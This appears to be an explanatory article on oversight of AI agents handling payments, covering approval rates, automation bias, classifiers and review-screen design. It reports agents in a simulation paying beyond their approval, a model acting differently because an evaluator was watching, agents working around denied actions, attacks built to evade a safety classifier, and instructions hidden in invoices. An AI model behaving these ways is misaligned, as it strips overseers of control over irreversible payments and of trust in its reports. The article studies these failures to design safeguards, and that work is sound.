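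JPMorgan is stricter with agents it doesn't control. It blocks them from shopping with a customer's credit card when the customer has given them the card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Other systems let an agent prepare a payment but require the customer to confirm it. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes one at a digital bank, where the agent reads the payee, account and amount from a message or a photographed bill and checks them against banking rules before the customer confirms.

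Card networks want to let AI agents do more. Mastercard plans to build identity, consent and spending limits into tokens, the codes that replace card numbers. It also reports that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase alone. Six banks, including Bank of America and ING, warned in September that it is unclear who bears the loss when such a purchase goes wrong (PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026)). In *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*, Mathur quotes HDFC Bank's head of technology as saying that responsibility for whatever an agent does "will finally come back to the bank".

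### Mistakes that agents make with money

The best available evidence on AI agents' payment errors comes from a simulation, *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which ran four current AI models eight times on each of 50 tasks at two invented banks. The models had to read records, obtain permission and make payments. They completed between 34 and 55 percent of attempts without a fault, depending on the model and the type of task. The tasks were difficult, so a bank would not see these rates on ordinary invoices.

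Nine of the tasks that Rupawalla audited required approval before a payment. In 41 of the 255 attempts that reached payment, the agent paid without approval or paid an amount other than the one approved. In one attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. Grok 4.7 broke no approval rule in 67 attempts, but a bank still shouldn't rely on telling an agent to wait for approval. The payment software has to block any payment that lacks a matching approval.

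Other mistakes would have been hard to see from a summary. In five of eight attempts at one task, Claude Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers their full outstanding balances, totalling $32,800, instead of the authorized instalments, which came to $11,480. In another task, two of the models divided the correct total of $40,000 among three recipients in the wrong shares, so comparing the totals would not have revealed the error.

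### Accepting a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI.

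The size of the bias depends a lot on the task and on how researchers measure it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a careful method in which researchers record a person's judgement before showing them the machine's answer, then count how often a correct judgement becomes a wrong one. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the experiment measured automation bias only as following incorrect advice. A payment reviewer is more likely to face an agent's summary that leaves out an incorrect payment or describes it as normal.

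### What approval figures can and can't show

Developers of AI agents have published figures on approval that banks have not. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running a command that might do harm. Users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

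Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it, just as a high override rate can't show that staff ignore warnings. The 39 percent doesn't prove that users read carefully either, since a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted error is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to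 about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran this study itself, and the findings supported a change it wanted to make to its product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to look carefully than a bank reviewer approving a $10 million payment. Even so, missing six out of seven clearly dangerous commands is a poor result.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 percent of the 116 that it missed. Although six is a small number, this suggests that the testers were least useful on the commands that the classifier missed.

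In one version of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do. The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them. The 148 leave out every request that users refused, so 133 out of 148 is not the rate at which users approved bad requests. The protection still depended largely on users' approvals, because only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision in advance and the rest returned it to the user while the agent was working.

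People also approve actions they can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, someone who lets an agent run a setup script has approved whatever the script contains. Like the known bank errors, these reports can't show how often approval works.

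*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that frequent approval could reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the job rather than trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work when the agent takes an hour to write a program, but a wire transfer leaves no time for it.

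### When output doubles and the reviewers don't

An agent can prepare more work than people have time to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

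Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target. But the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

Because the company was also growing, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its starting level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number that a person reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

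It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and a reviewer who approves without a comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects. They also studied only one company, where developers chose when to start using AI, and their stricter comparison puts AI's own effect closer to 1.5 times than to two times. A payments team would have less room to experiment, because it can't undo a wire the way a developer can restore an earlier version of the code.

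### A batch of 200 supplier payments

The figures in this example are invented. A manufacturer's AI agent prepares 200 supplier payments on Wednesday for release on Friday. The correct total is $2,400,000. A supplier in Toronto has sent an invoice for "$40,000", meaning Canadian dollars, but the agent enters 40,000 US dollars. At 1.40 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the company owes the supplier US$28,571 and is about to overpay by US$11,429.

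In its summary for the reviewer, the agent correctly states that it matched 200 invoices to approved suppliers, that every amount agrees with its invoice, and that the total is $2,411,429. The total is too high by less than half a percent, well within normal weekly variation, so the reviewer approves the batch in about a minute. Like the emails at Citibank, the summary describes what the maker intended rather than what the payments will do.

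Reading all 200 entries might not help. It would take an hour and 40 minutes at half a minute each, and the reviewer would see "40,000" with a dollar sign on both the invoice and the screen.

Alternatively, the payment software can calculate how the batch will change the company's accounts and compare the result with the contracts and purchase orders, which the agent can't edit.

| Calculated from the outgoing payments | Result |
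|---|---|
| Total leaving the US dollar account | $2,411,429 |
| Total due under the purchase orders, in US dollars | $2,400,000 |
| Unexplained difference | $11,429 |
| Payments that agree with the contract, purchase order and known bank details | 194 |
| Exception: wrong currency | 1 payment, of US$40,000 on a contract in Canadian dollars |
| Exception: changed bank details | 3 payments |
| Exception: first payment to a new supplier | 2 payments |

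The review takes 32 minutes, with five minutes for each of the six exceptions and two for the totals. The reviewer refuses the Toronto payment without needing to notice anything unusual about the invoice.

If the agent had entered a ¥4 million invoice as $4 million, the error would have been easier to catch, because the total would have nearly tripled and someone might have noticed even from the summary. Listing each payment matters most for smaller errors. It would also reveal the wrong shares in Rupawalla's $40,000 distribution, which comparing totals could not.

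The calculated list can also miss errors. If the agent had created the Toronto supplier's record with US dollars as the currency, and the software had compared the payment with that record, the exception would not have appeared on the list, because the list and the payment would have shared a source. The company can look for such gaps by having someone check ten of the 194 ordinary payments each week against the original documents. After 50 weeks without finding an error, it could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.6 percent of these payments were wrong. That rate still allows for one wrong payment in every batch, so the sample helps the company check the software but doesn't protect the current week's payments.

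Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people make better decisions when they see an action's effects. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, an agent may send an auditor only summary totals. The recipient, tool and file name all look fine, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file it is about to send.

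| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

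Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect as well may have helped further, but the results are also consistent with no added benefit. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers who saw the log and reviewers who saw the stated effect did equally well, with each group approving seven of 30 unsafe actions. Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which should have made them more suspicious than a payments clerk. They still approved a quarter of the unsafe actions on the best screen, so even a good screen needs a hard block behind it.

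### Working rules for reviewing an agent

The software should calculate effects from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's explanation. Hossain and colleagues built their monitor this way. The explanation can help someone investigating an exception, but the reviewer should see it after the figures. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much unless they could easily verify the answer. In the same research, people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, which is similar to the independent checking that works best for payments.

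A reviewer's approval should cover one exact payment. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a design proposal for a bank, ties each approval to a particular account, payee, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval. The agent has no credential to pay without approval. A payment system built like this would have rejected the $51,800 transfer in Rupawalla's simulation.

People have limited attention, so the software should filter which actions they review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. An agent could then correct a draft payment without approval, because nothing has left the company. Even a small payment to changed bank details would always go to a person, because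 fraudsters often try a small payment first.

Holding an irreversible action is less disruptive than it seems when the software works ahead. The batch in the example is ready on Wednesday and due on Friday, so the software can hold the six exceptions for two days and still release the other 194 on time. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. A payment screen could do this by stating that the bank can't recall the money.

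Reviewers also need to be able to refuse payments without being penalized. If a company counts late payments against the reviewer but wrong ones against the agent, the reviewer has a reason to approve. Refusing one payment should take no more clicks than approving it and should not hold up the other 199. In the 2,784-person experiment, people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more work, and requiring a report for every refusal similarly adds work for the reviewer.

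When a user denies an agent one action, the agent may try another way to reach the same goal. This is often what the user wants, but it is dangerous with payments. If an approver refuses an agent's US$40,000 payment to Toronto, the agent might try two payments of US$20,000. The software should therefore block the invoice until a person has resolved the problem, instead of blocking only the refused payment.

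### How far the comparison with bank approval goes

The comparison is strong when a person approves a description of what the agent meant to do. Citibank's approver and the manufacturer's reviewer are in nearly the same position, since neither can see the outgoing payments. The comparison also holds for steps that are harmless individually. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* warns that actions an agent is authorized to take individually can combine to produce unintended outcomes, as happened in Flexcube when one box was set without the other two.

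It is weaker where software can check the work automatically. A bank can run an agent on 10,000 of last year's invoices overnight and compare every payment with the correct one, which would take human makers months. It can repeat this after each change to the agent. Seeding errors also takes little effort, at least for testing the automatic checks.

An agent may behave differently when it is being tested, as people do. In one development run of Bank-World, Gemini split a $204 credit into two, writing that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", though nobody had asked for two. The split did no harm, but a bank testing an agent should remove signs that the agent is being tested and compare the results with a sample of live payments.

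Software can also simulate an action before taking it. A trial run of the Revlon entry would have listed every wire without sending any. For actions inside a company's own systems, a simulation may show most of what a reviewer needs to know. It can't show whether an invoice is genuine or whether the person who sent new bank details works for the supplier.

An agent's errors also follow a different pattern from a clerk's. An agent doesn't get tired and rarely mistypes a digit, but it can make the same mistake every time the same situation arises. In Bank-World, two models from different companies made 15 faulty attempts at the $40,000 distribution, and all 15 produced identical wrong payments. In another task, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees, in 27 of 32 attempts overall.

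Buying a second AI model from another company to act as the checker doesn't make its errors independent of the first model's. Germany's central bank has a similar concern, that many companies' treasury agents could act alike because they rely on similar models (PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026)). One advantage of repeated errors is that once someone has found the first, the bank can search its records for every other payment with the same features and correct them all.

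### Whether people should still approve routine payments

Many payments already go out without a person's approval, so ending human approval of routine payments would extend an existing practice. The executives in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* expect this to happen, and describe software that approves routine items within limits and sends exceptions to employees.

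In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added almost nothing to the classifier. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Routine approval can also do damage, because a manager who believes that someone reads every payment may see no need to pay for a hard block.

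However, the classifier missed 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands and 7 percent of attacks in a separate set that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to defeat it. Developers can undo much of what a coding agent does, but a bank may have to sue to get its money back. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, and Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial work unsupervised. Requiring a second person to approve payments also deters theft, and may stop a thief who has hidden instructions for the agent in an invoice.

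The size of the payments probably determines whether reading the ordinary ones is worth the money. Spending half a minute on each of the 194 ordinary payments in the example takes about 81 hours over 50 weeks, or $8,100 at $100 an hour. If the software misses one wrong payment a year among them, and the reviewer catches 5 percent of what it misses, as Anthropic's testers did, he stops one error in 20 years. The reading then pays for itself only if that error would have cost at least $162,000, and the average payment in the batch is $12,000.

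If the reviewer catches half of the missed errors, the break-even loss falls to $16,200, which is still more than the average payment. The reviewer's time would be better spent on the exceptions at this manufacturer. For a bank that sends wires of several million dollars each, the same half minute of review is worth paying for even at the 5 percent rate, and a slower check of the effects would be worth more.

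The 5 percent figure comes from coding, so a company should measure its own before it removes any reviewers. It can run the automatic check and the human review side by side for a few months, without sharing results between them, and record which errors each catches that the other misses. It should also plant errors in a copy of the system. If the reviewer catches errors the software misses in payments to new suppliers, but none in repeat payments to existing ones, the company should keep human approval for payments to new suppliers.
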